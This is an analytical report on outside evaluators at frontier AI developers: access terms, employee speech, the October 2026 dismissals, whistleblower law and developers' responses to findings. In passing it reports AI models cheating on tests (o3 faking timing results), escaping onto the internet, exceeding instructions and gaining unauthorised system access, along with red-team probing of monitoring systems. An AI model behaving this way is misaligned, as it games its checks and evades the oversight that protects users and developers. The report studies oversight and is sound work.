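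Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they now do mainly through publications because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set safety standards. And readers could tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. This last argument goes somewhat against the interest of her employer, METR, because readers who can examine the evidence need its opinion less. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make complete transparency impossible.

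Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the acceleration report came out, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic had removed a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the arguments, and promised that it would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

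His argument is strong for this subject. Everyone may be safer if a company publishes enough detail for its rivals to copy a monitoring system, but if they can copy a faster way of doing AI research, the first of Cotra's benefits becomes a harm. However, the argument applies much better to evidence about what is causing the acceleration than to evidence about how large it is. Anthropic also profits from keeping both kinds of evidence secret.

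McCandlish's argument also doesn't address the problem of judging the evaluator. A second group of experts, with no stake in a rival developer, could reduce that problem without publishing a roadmap if they read all 100 pages and said publicly whether they agreed with METR. They might well reach a different conclusion, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the evidence. thezvi would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

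## Can employees speak freely to outsiders?

Employees know things about a developer that its records may not show, and some of the most useful are about warnings that managers heard and set aside. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, which cites The New York Times. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings in its answer to an earlier letter about its safety. An evaluator with the monitoring records might have found that monitoring was thin, but might not have learned that executives knew and went ahead.

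Staff can also tell outsiders which rules people ignore. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model, according to a letter to Altman from members of Congress Warren and Trahan. Microsoft denied this at first and changed its account after a former OpenAI employee disclosed it. The Sun Journal reported that testers squeezed the evaluations of GPT-4o, the first major model to which OpenAI applied its new safety framework, into a single week although employees complained. An outsider who saw only the test results might not have known how rushed the work was.

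Staff can also tell an evaluator where to look. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, Mother Jones reports. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An engineer who knows which transcripts matter could save such a team days of searching.

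Employees aren't always right. They may see only part of a project, resent a manager, or own shares that would lose value after a bad report. Their statements are often most useful as leads that an evaluator can check against the records.

### Four kinds of conversation

Employees probably speak to outsiders most often in arranged interviews, where the company chooses or approves the people an evaluator meets. The evaluator gets someone who knows the subject and has had time to prepare. But the company can leave out an employee who disagreed with a decision. Employees may also be careful about what they say if a colleague is listening, as Iraqi scientists were when weapons inspectors interviewed them with officials present.

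METR asked for private interviews in its October proposals so that employees could speak without anyone else listening. These interviews may not be anonymous, since whoever books the room knows who went in. Employees may not get even this much privacy. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Altman in 2023, the investigation that followed gave staff no way to share information confidentially with the investigators, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

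Evaluators who share an office with staff can also learn from everyday contact. METR's team at Anthropic can ask an engineer at lunch why a test keeps failing, without having to request a meeting. Evaluators could learn in a similar way from messages between colleagues, but none of OpenAI's new evaluators can read its internal Slack.

In the last channel, an employee talks to an evaluator, a journalist or a legislator without the company's approval. The company doesn't choose who speaks or what they discuss, but the employee may lose their job. An evaluator may also be unable to use the information without exposing the employee or breaking its own agreement with the company.

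Limiting which employees an evaluator can talk to can greatly reduce the chance that the evaluator hears about a problem. Suppose ten employees know that a team has stopped running a required test, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator they are free to talk to. An evaluator who can talk to all ten has an 89% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.8^10). If the company has approved only two of the ten, the chance falls to 36%. If those two are nervous and only half as likely to speak, it falls to 19%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each employee decides independently, although one frightening event could silence all ten at once.

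### What staff may say at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has told employees that they should share information with METR, except in certain categories, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. One exception is model architecture, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research requires Apollo to involve OpenAI before any serious conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list. Apollo can ask OpenAI to add people to the list, which helps when Apollo already knows whom it needs. It doesn't help much with an employee Apollo has never heard of who doesn't want management to know about the conversation.

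Both companies are trying to keep secrets from their rivals. Anthropic mostly lists subjects, while OpenAI also lists approved people. A list of subjects seems better suited to the purpose, because approved employees can still reveal trade secrets, and the approval rule may stop someone else from saying only that monitoring alerts go unread at weekends.

### The attestation rule

Even after an approved conversation, Apollo can publish what it heard only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo has independent proof. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the terms thezvi quotes. The general protocols in OpenAI's November announcement include a section on employee discussions and attestation, so OpenAI's other evaluators may have to follow a similar rule.

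Sometimes readers will lose nothing under the rule. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo has access to relevant training data, so it can look for the rewards, find them and publish the result. Apollo knew where to look because of the engineer's remark, but the published finding depends on better evidence.

Now suppose the engineer says that her team proposed a test for hidden deception, and that a manager rejected it in a meeting because a bad result would have delayed a release. If nobody wrote this down, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI might ask the manager, who remembers a different reason, and decline in good faith to confirm her account. Apollo then couldn't publish it, even if she was right.

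The rule has some benefits. A new employee might confidently tell Apollo that nobody monitors a certain model when another team does. Without a check, Apollo could repeat the mistake in a public report, where readers may trust it because it comes from an evaluator. Staff may also talk more freely if they know that an offhand remark won't appear in print. The rule also gives OpenAI a chance to notice when a remark contains a trade secret.

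But the facts this rule blocks are often the ones interviews are best at uncovering: what people considered and rejected, why, and whether anyone takes a policy seriously. Records may confirm some of these, but Apollo can see only the records within its agreed scope. The published terms don't make clear whether a second employee's account would count as independently establishing a fact. If it would, the rule is much less restrictive, because Apollo could confirm the engineer's story with someone else who attended the meeting.

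Asking for an attestation can also expose the employee. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm what happened in a five-person meeting, and OpenAI has approved only one attendee to talk to Apollo, OpenAI can guess who told Apollo. Apollo could make this harder by sending its questions in batches and mixing in facts it learned from documents. It could also wait until it has spoken to several people about the same subject.

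Apollo's right to report a refusal is a safeguard because it lets readers know when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, which makes OpenAI's silence look less innocent. Readers still can't take a refusal as an admission, because OpenAI may be protecting a secret or the employee may have been wrong. How much they learn depends on how specific Apollo can be. They would learn very little from "OpenAI declined one attestation" but a good deal from "OpenAI declined to confirm why it dropped a deception test." Apollo Research describes its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

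A looser rule could let evaluators publish what staff said, labelled as unconfirmed, alongside the company's reply. Readers would see more errors but would also learn about decisions that were never written down.

### The October 2026 dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response. All three had pressed OpenAI to keep its models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor them.

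On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. According to the Hindustan Times, the company's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of OpenAI's models. Balesni said investigators named Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research and a METR contractor on the Hugging Face investigation. On some of the phones they found Signal chats with him that used disappearing messages. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

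OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI also said the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

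Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them that the problem was their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. But Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him for his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor models, and Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

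Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes the reason for Wang's dismissal harder to understand.

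All three deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal on readable reasoning, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt, who now works at METR, denies being The Information's source. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

These accounts conflict, but several could be partly true. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for a leak about its model designs, a subject that even Anthropic's more generous rule puts off limits. Disappearing messages make it hard for an employee to prove that a conversation was harmless, though Korbak replies that people throughout Silicon Valley treat them as basic security practice. But OpenAI's public statements don't identify any secret that any of the three revealed, and all three say they received no written explanation.

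In a letter of 29 October, House Democrats asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", a judgement that no one has established as fact.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four evaluators OpenAI announced in November. Still, all three researchers saw the terms of OpenAI's agreements with the evaluators as a retreat from Altman's promise. According to NPR, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors got an employee's level of access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

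The dismissals could discourage other staff, whatever the reason for them. An employee who knows only that OpenAI fired its main contact with METR after looking at his messages can't tell which message was the mistake, so the safest response is to avoid evaluators. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties. He isn't neutral, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff, but the fear would be reasonable. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are."

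### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

Confidentiality agreements bar employees from revealing secrets, while non-disparagement agreements bar them from criticising the company, even using only public information. OpenAI used to require both from people who left. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, reported that the terms lasted for life and that a former employee could break them just by admitting they existed. People who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company.

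After Piper's report, OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would not take back vested equity, and it released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms. Its confidentiality terms remain. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns allows staff to report to government agencies and gives them an anonymous hotline, but forbids them to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, called this the most comprehensive public commitment from a leading AI company, and said that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none at the time.

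### Whom the law lets employees tell

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose dangers or violations of the law. It covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's other requirements. Those requirements include publishing a safety framework and following it, so a covered employee who knows that a large developer ignores its framework may be protected even if no disaster is imminent.

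The law protects these employees only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. An embedded evaluator is none of these. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report suspected violations of law, but it too mainly protects reports to public bodies and to people inside the company.

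In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Staff can report through the company's own channel or go straight to the authorities, and the European AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool. People who go public have protection only in limited cases, for example if the authorities failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. The directive also allows a company to have a third party run its internal reporting channel, so a developer could appoint an evaluator to run it. Staff who reported a breach through that channel would have legal protection.

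| Whom the employee tells | California's SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A manager or internal reporting channel | Yes, if they have authority over the employee or can investigate as a fellow safety employee | Yes |
| A public authority | Yes, for the attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, for the competent authorities |
| The press or public | No | Only in limited cases |
| A private evaluator | No | Only if the evaluator runs a reporting channel for the company |

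US federal law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't give them the same immunity for telling an outside evaluator such as METR. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, proposed federal protection for AI employees, but it also focused on reports to officials and to people inside the company.

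The dismissals show why it matters who receives a disclosure. SB 53 probably doesn't help Korbak if OpenAI fired him for the way he talked to METR, but it might if OpenAI fired him for warning his managers that they were losing the ability to monitor dangerous models. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

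An employee can still take the same information to the authorities. In the week OpenAI announced its evaluators, California's attorney general sued the company over what he called 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. An OpenAI employee who reported another such incident to the attorney general's office could have legal protection that they wouldn't have if they told an evaluator working beside them.

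### More speech, or more control?

Supporters of authorised access can argue that it reaches people who would never become whistleblowers. Most employees won't risk their jobs to describe a badly run test, but many would describe it to a visitor their manager had told them to help. At Anthropic, where the default is to share, METR can probably hear from far more people than any journalist could. Much of what it hears will be mundane, but evaluators often need such details to judge whether a safeguard works.

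A company with an official channel for talking to outsiders could treat every other conversation as misconduct. Korbak said OpenAI told him that he had used "unsanctioned channels" with a third party. He had talked to Greenblatt both on OpenAI's Slack, which was an approved channel, and on Signal. Safety researchers at rival companies and nonprofits have long written papers together and argued about each other's work, and a strict list of approved contacts could make some of these ordinary professional conversations grounds for dismissal.

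OpenAI's confidentiality agreements already let it act against leaks before it gave evaluators access. That access created more conversations in which someone might break a rule, and it gave the company a record of some of them. It is hard to say whether OpenAI's staff can now tell outsiders more overall, because a few approved people can discuss subjects they previously couldn't, but everyone else has a recent reason to keep quiet.

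The terms on which employees may speak to evaluators matter more than whether a company has admitted evaluators. A company could promise in writing not to punish employees for talking to an evaluator in good faith, and not to ask the evaluator who said what. It could still punish someone who gave METR the design of its next model, provided it had told staff that the design was off limits. Apollo could also help by reporting how many unapproved employees it asked to speak to and how many of those requests OpenAI granted.

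## Have AI developers changed their conduct because outsiders were let in?

AI developers have fixed faults that outsiders found, and have often credited the outsiders publicly. Cases in which an evaluator's finding delayed a release or stopped a training run are much harder to find. The evidence for some fixes is also much stronger than for others. It depends on whether the finding came before the change, whether the company credited the finding, and whether anyone outside the company checked that the change worked.

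### The gpt-oss review

The fullest public record of outsiders' advice and a developer's response comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss release in August 2025. Because OpenAI could not recall the model once people had downloaded it, it first tested whether a malicious user could fine-tune the model past "High", a danger threshold in its safety framework. To do this, it trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. METR and other reviewers read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, along with a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini.

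METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR compared the six urgent recommendations with OpenAI's published paper and judged that OpenAI had carried out five and partly addressed the sixth. For example, OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, a biology test whose earlier version had inflated their scores. It also separated failures caused by a model's refusal from those caused by a lack of ability.

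In its sixth recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI described a holistic judgement and later mentioned "internal pre-registered thresholds". METR's review improved the test, but OpenAI didn't tell METR what the thresholds were or how it had chosen them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives reasons for rejecting three recommendations from its reviewers. One was to use a technique that keeps the best of several attempts on every evaluation, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to drop the ProtocolQA test from the danger thresholds because it is an imperfect match for real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal. The third was to compare how often open and closed models refuse, which OpenAI thought would reveal little. OpenAI didn't adopt eight recommendations from METR alone,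 so the public list of reasons looks incomplete, although METR says OpenAI explained why it didn't adopt them.

OpenAI's terms may also have raised the acceptance rate, because it considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A reviewer who thought OpenAI needed three more months of experiments could not have recommended them under those terms. METR also did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

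In this case the finding came before the change, and OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that the reviewers' feedback had changed the final fine-tuning process. METR did check OpenAI's work, but it only read what OpenAI reported and did not rerun the experiments. OpenAI made METR delete a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper, because it treats drafts as confidential. Comparing the two versions would have given the public the best evidence of what the review changed.

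None of this shows that the review affected the release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model stayed below High even after the hostile fine-tuning, and OpenAI released it. The group might have reached the same conclusion from the original experiments.

### Fixes after government testing

The clearest cases of outside access changing a developer's conduct involve security weaknesses. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed them within one business day. Because the weaknesses were new and the repair was so quick, a new law or pressure from investors is unlikely to explain it. But the centre was testing a version that OpenAI had already released, so the finding protected users without affecting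 the launch.

The UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 that August. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, OpenAI changed its safeguards, and the institute tested them again. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Such retesting is better evidence than a company's statement that it has fixed something, because the people who found the weaknesses also checked the fixes.

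Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found weaknesses both before and after release, and that Anthropic fixed them. The company responded to one finding by redesigning part of its safeguards instead of making a single repair.

The government bodies confirmed the collaboration, but mostly by pointing readers to the companies' own accounts. The AI Security Institute welcomed the two posts, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American centre, referred to the "concrete security improvements" they described. Both bodies would have had good reason to object to a false account, but the public has no independent results from before and after the repairs.

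Anthropic also built a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect attempts to misuse its models for nuclear purposes, and used it on conversations with Claude. This change in conduct probably depended on the government's expertise, since few companies know which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous. The public evidence that the classifier works comes from Anthropic's own early data.

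Retesting doesn't always happen. In 2026, the UK institute found a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking, and OpenAI updated them. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem then prevented the institute from verifying the final version. Even a successful retest would have had limits. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings researchers tested.

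### Two reviews of internal monitoring

METR (2026) reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the internal monitoring and security systems that Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents. He found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had repaired by the time METR published. METR thought none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

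METR and Redwood Research did a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and their company laptops never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed all the ones that affected safeguards it was using, but CNA reports that the evaluators had not verified this.

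OpenAI had more time than Anthropic to make repairs before its exercise was reported, so OpenAI's "all" and Anthropic's "some" don't show that OpenAI responded better. The public summary of the OpenAI exercise appeared on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the exercise ended, while METR wrote up the Anthropic exercise soon after it ended.

OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring while the evaluators were there, and they assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July. Its staff might have fixed some of the weaknesses anyway. OpenAI says the findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system", which is plausible, but it doesn't say which improvements it would otherwise have missed. The 61-page report OpenAI received might help identify them, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary.

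| Case | Did the finding come first? | Did the company credit it? | Did an outsider check the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss review, 2025 | Yes | Yes | METR checked the published paper, not the experiments |
| US centre and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No published check |
| UK institute and OpenAI's biology safeguards, 2025 | Yes, repeatedly | Yes | Yes, by retesting, according to OpenAI |
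| Government testing at Anthropic, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Testing continued, but no published results for each repair |
| UK institute and GPT-5.5, 2026 | Yes | — | Not the final version |
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Yes | — | No published check |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Yes, but OpenAI was already changing the system | Yes, in general terms | No |

### How often do companies respond?

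Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, tries to measure how often companies act on outside findings, which a list of successes can't show. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The study identified 211 adverse findings about particular models or developers, of which 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had made public and attributed to the finding.

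Companies may have acted on some of that 86% of serious findings, because a developer that quietly repaired a fault, or announced the repair without naming the evaluator, would count as not responding. Companies have good reason to keep some security repairs quiet. But if responses are usually private, the public can't tell a developer that fixes everything from one that fixes nothing.

The count also includes outside evaluations by people who had no special access. It would be more useful here to compare how often companies respond to embedded evaluators with how often they respond to researchers who can use only the public product. If the rates were similar, deeper access might still help outsiders find more faults, but it wouldn't make companies more willing to act on them.

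Governments responded publicly more often than the companies' record might suggest. The study found policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but binding action in only one case.

### Has an outside finding stopped a release or a training run?

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, three weeks after Altman had endorsed outside evaluation, but Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

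The other large decisions of the year also followed events inside the company. In July, OpenAI restricted an unreleased model that, among other incidents, had got onto the internet and posted benchmark results it was supposed to keep private. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes that decision as a response to the company's own safety concerns. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack may have made OpenAI's managers more cautious later in the year, but there is no public evidence that it changed any of these decisions.

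In an older case, an adverse finding did not prevent a release. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its launch in April 2025, and found that the model cheated on roughly 1–2% of test attempts. In one timed test, o3 replaced the timing functions so that its program appeared to run much faster than it did. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* reports METR's warning that conventional tests could no longer reliably detect such behaviour. METR did not consider the cheating enough to call o3 inherently dangerous, so OpenAI was not overruling an evaluator that had told it to stop.

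An outside finding did interrupt sales in June 2026, because the government had the power to restrict them. US officials found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic then took its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks. It isn't clear whether officials found the weakness through access Anthropic had given them. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had responded to government findings of weaknesses with repairs.

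There is no clear public case of a company stopping or delaying a release or a training run because of something found by an evaluator it had let in voluntarily. In a November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI promises to explain how outside assessments have shaped its decisions to release models, but its examples show only that experts' opinions were part of the evidence, not that they changed the outcome. Such cases could exist in private, since a company might be reluctant to announce that outsiders had found its next model unsafe, especially before a share offering. But companies have publicised repairs, and a delayed release would be even better evidence that they take evaluators seriously.

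### Short windows and missing tests

Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that evaluations can help by letting developers test, fix and retest a model before deciding whether to release it. That takes time, and outside testers often get little of it. A short window limits both what evaluators find and what the company can change before launch. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it on 22 September 2026, and METR's summary of the tests appeared the same day. Anthropic may have known the results earlier, but the public had no time to discuss them before the release.

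Some tests that outsiders expected didn't take place. Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time when it launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar American organisations did get access. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, as Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request apparently covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

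Neither company seems to have broken a binding promise, because developers give the institute access voluntarily. The institute also kept some access. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, which suggests that it was following American policy rather than avoiding scrutiny. Still, the institute had repeatedly tested the repairs of 2025, and a year later it could lose access to a model without having done anything wrong. Developers also have less reason to plan around an evaluator's visit if it may not happen.

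METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Amodei was calling for slower progress. This is weaker evidence against access than it first appears, because the acceleration began around October 2025, long before METR's team arrived, and Amodei had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. The finding shows that a company can admit outsiders and speed up at the same time, so inviting them in is poor evidence of restraint.

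### Has the industry become more open?

If access made developers more willing to disclose information, they might publish more. The longest-running measure of this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each developer out of 100 using separate indicators of what it makes public. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third and latest edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were especially secretive about the data and computing power they used for training.

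Part of this fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. It also raised the standard for adequate disclosure, so a company could publish exactly what it published in 2024 and still lose points. The index also covered four developers for the first time: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Their average of 21.5 would have lowered the overall figure even if every other company's score had stayed the same.

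These changes probably don't explain everything. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI, while IBM rose to 95, the highest score in any edition. The harder test applied to every company, so such different results suggest that some disclosed less than others under the new standard. To measure the change properly, researchers would have to score the companies' 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators.

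Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. This is consistent with the record before 2026, when most outside access was also voluntary.

The index can't show whether access helped. It came out in December 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators. It also gives most credit for information that evaluators may be unable to publish. METR could persuade Anthropic to monitor its agents better, and report the improvement publicly, without either organization disclosing more about training data. IBM could raise its score by publishing documents without letting anyone into its offices. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored badly even though they release model weights.

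A later edition could record which developers admit evaluators and compare changes in their scores with changes in other developers' scores. The most useful measure would be disclosure about safety and internal deployment, because evaluators seldom ask companies to publish their training data.

### What else changed in 2026?

Most of the pressures on AI companies in 2026 pushed them towards both better safeguards and more outside access. In July, for example, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Because of these incidents, it then announced changes to its security and said it was planning an independent review by METR. Anyone who later noticed that Anthropic had admitted METR and improved its security might credit METR with changes that Anthropic had made before the review.

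The summer exercise at OpenAI presents the same problem, because it began in the month of the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI would have had strong reasons to improve its monitoring even if no outsider had seen it.

New laws also put pressure on developers. In a post on state and federal policy, OpenAI acknowledged that several large states had already passed laws on frontier AI, and asked for a national system in which the federal government would lead testing of the most advanced models. Companies that expect compulsory testing have reason to prepare for it. The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make it fix problems that might alarm investors but also make it less willing to disclose them.

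One way to separate access from these pressures would be to open only part of a company, chosen at random. Suppose a developer has 40 internal AI systems and draws lots to decide which 20 the evaluators may examine. Before they arrive, teams on both groups of systems keep 60% of their safety commitments. Six months later, the figure is 85% for the examined systems and 75% for the others. Incidents, laws and the share offering affect both groups, so access would account for:

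(85 − 60) − (75 − 60) = 10 percentage points

A simple comparison of the examined systems before and after would have credited access with all 25 points.

The result could still be misleading. If engineers fixed a fault on every system after evaluators found it on one, the unexamined systems would improve too, and the calculation would understate the effect. If staff moved careless work onto the unexamined systems, the calculation would overstate the effect. Somebody would also have to measure the unexamined systems without warning their teams, because expecting a check could change what the teams did.

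A smaller study could test whether evaluators find faults the company would have missed. Before a visit, the company could give a neutral party a sealed, dated list of the faults it already knew about and planned to fix. Any finding not on the list would be new to the company, and comparing repair dates would show whether it fixed those faults as quickly as the ones it had listed. This would have resolved much of the uncertainty about OpenAI's summer repairs while revealing little confidential information.

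Anthropic and OpenAI now give METR very different amounts of access, but with only two companies to compare, any difference in their conduct could reflect their managers, products or incidents. OpenAI's agreement with METR allows a slightly better comparison within one company, between the training run METR can examine and the runs it can't. However, OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run for METR to examine, and its staff would probably watch that run more closely than the others even without METR.

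## What did outside access achieve in closed states?

Secretive governments let foreign visitors into weapons sites and prison camps long before any AI developer admitted an evaluator. For some of these visits, the hosts' documents have since become public, or people who worked or suffered there have described what the visitors missed. We can therefore compare what outsiders concluded with what the host knew, which nobody can yet do for an AI company. In the six cases described here, it mattered a great deal who chose the places the visitors saw.

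### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They exempted underground tests largely because they disagreed about inspections. The Soviet Union wouldn't accept up to five inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

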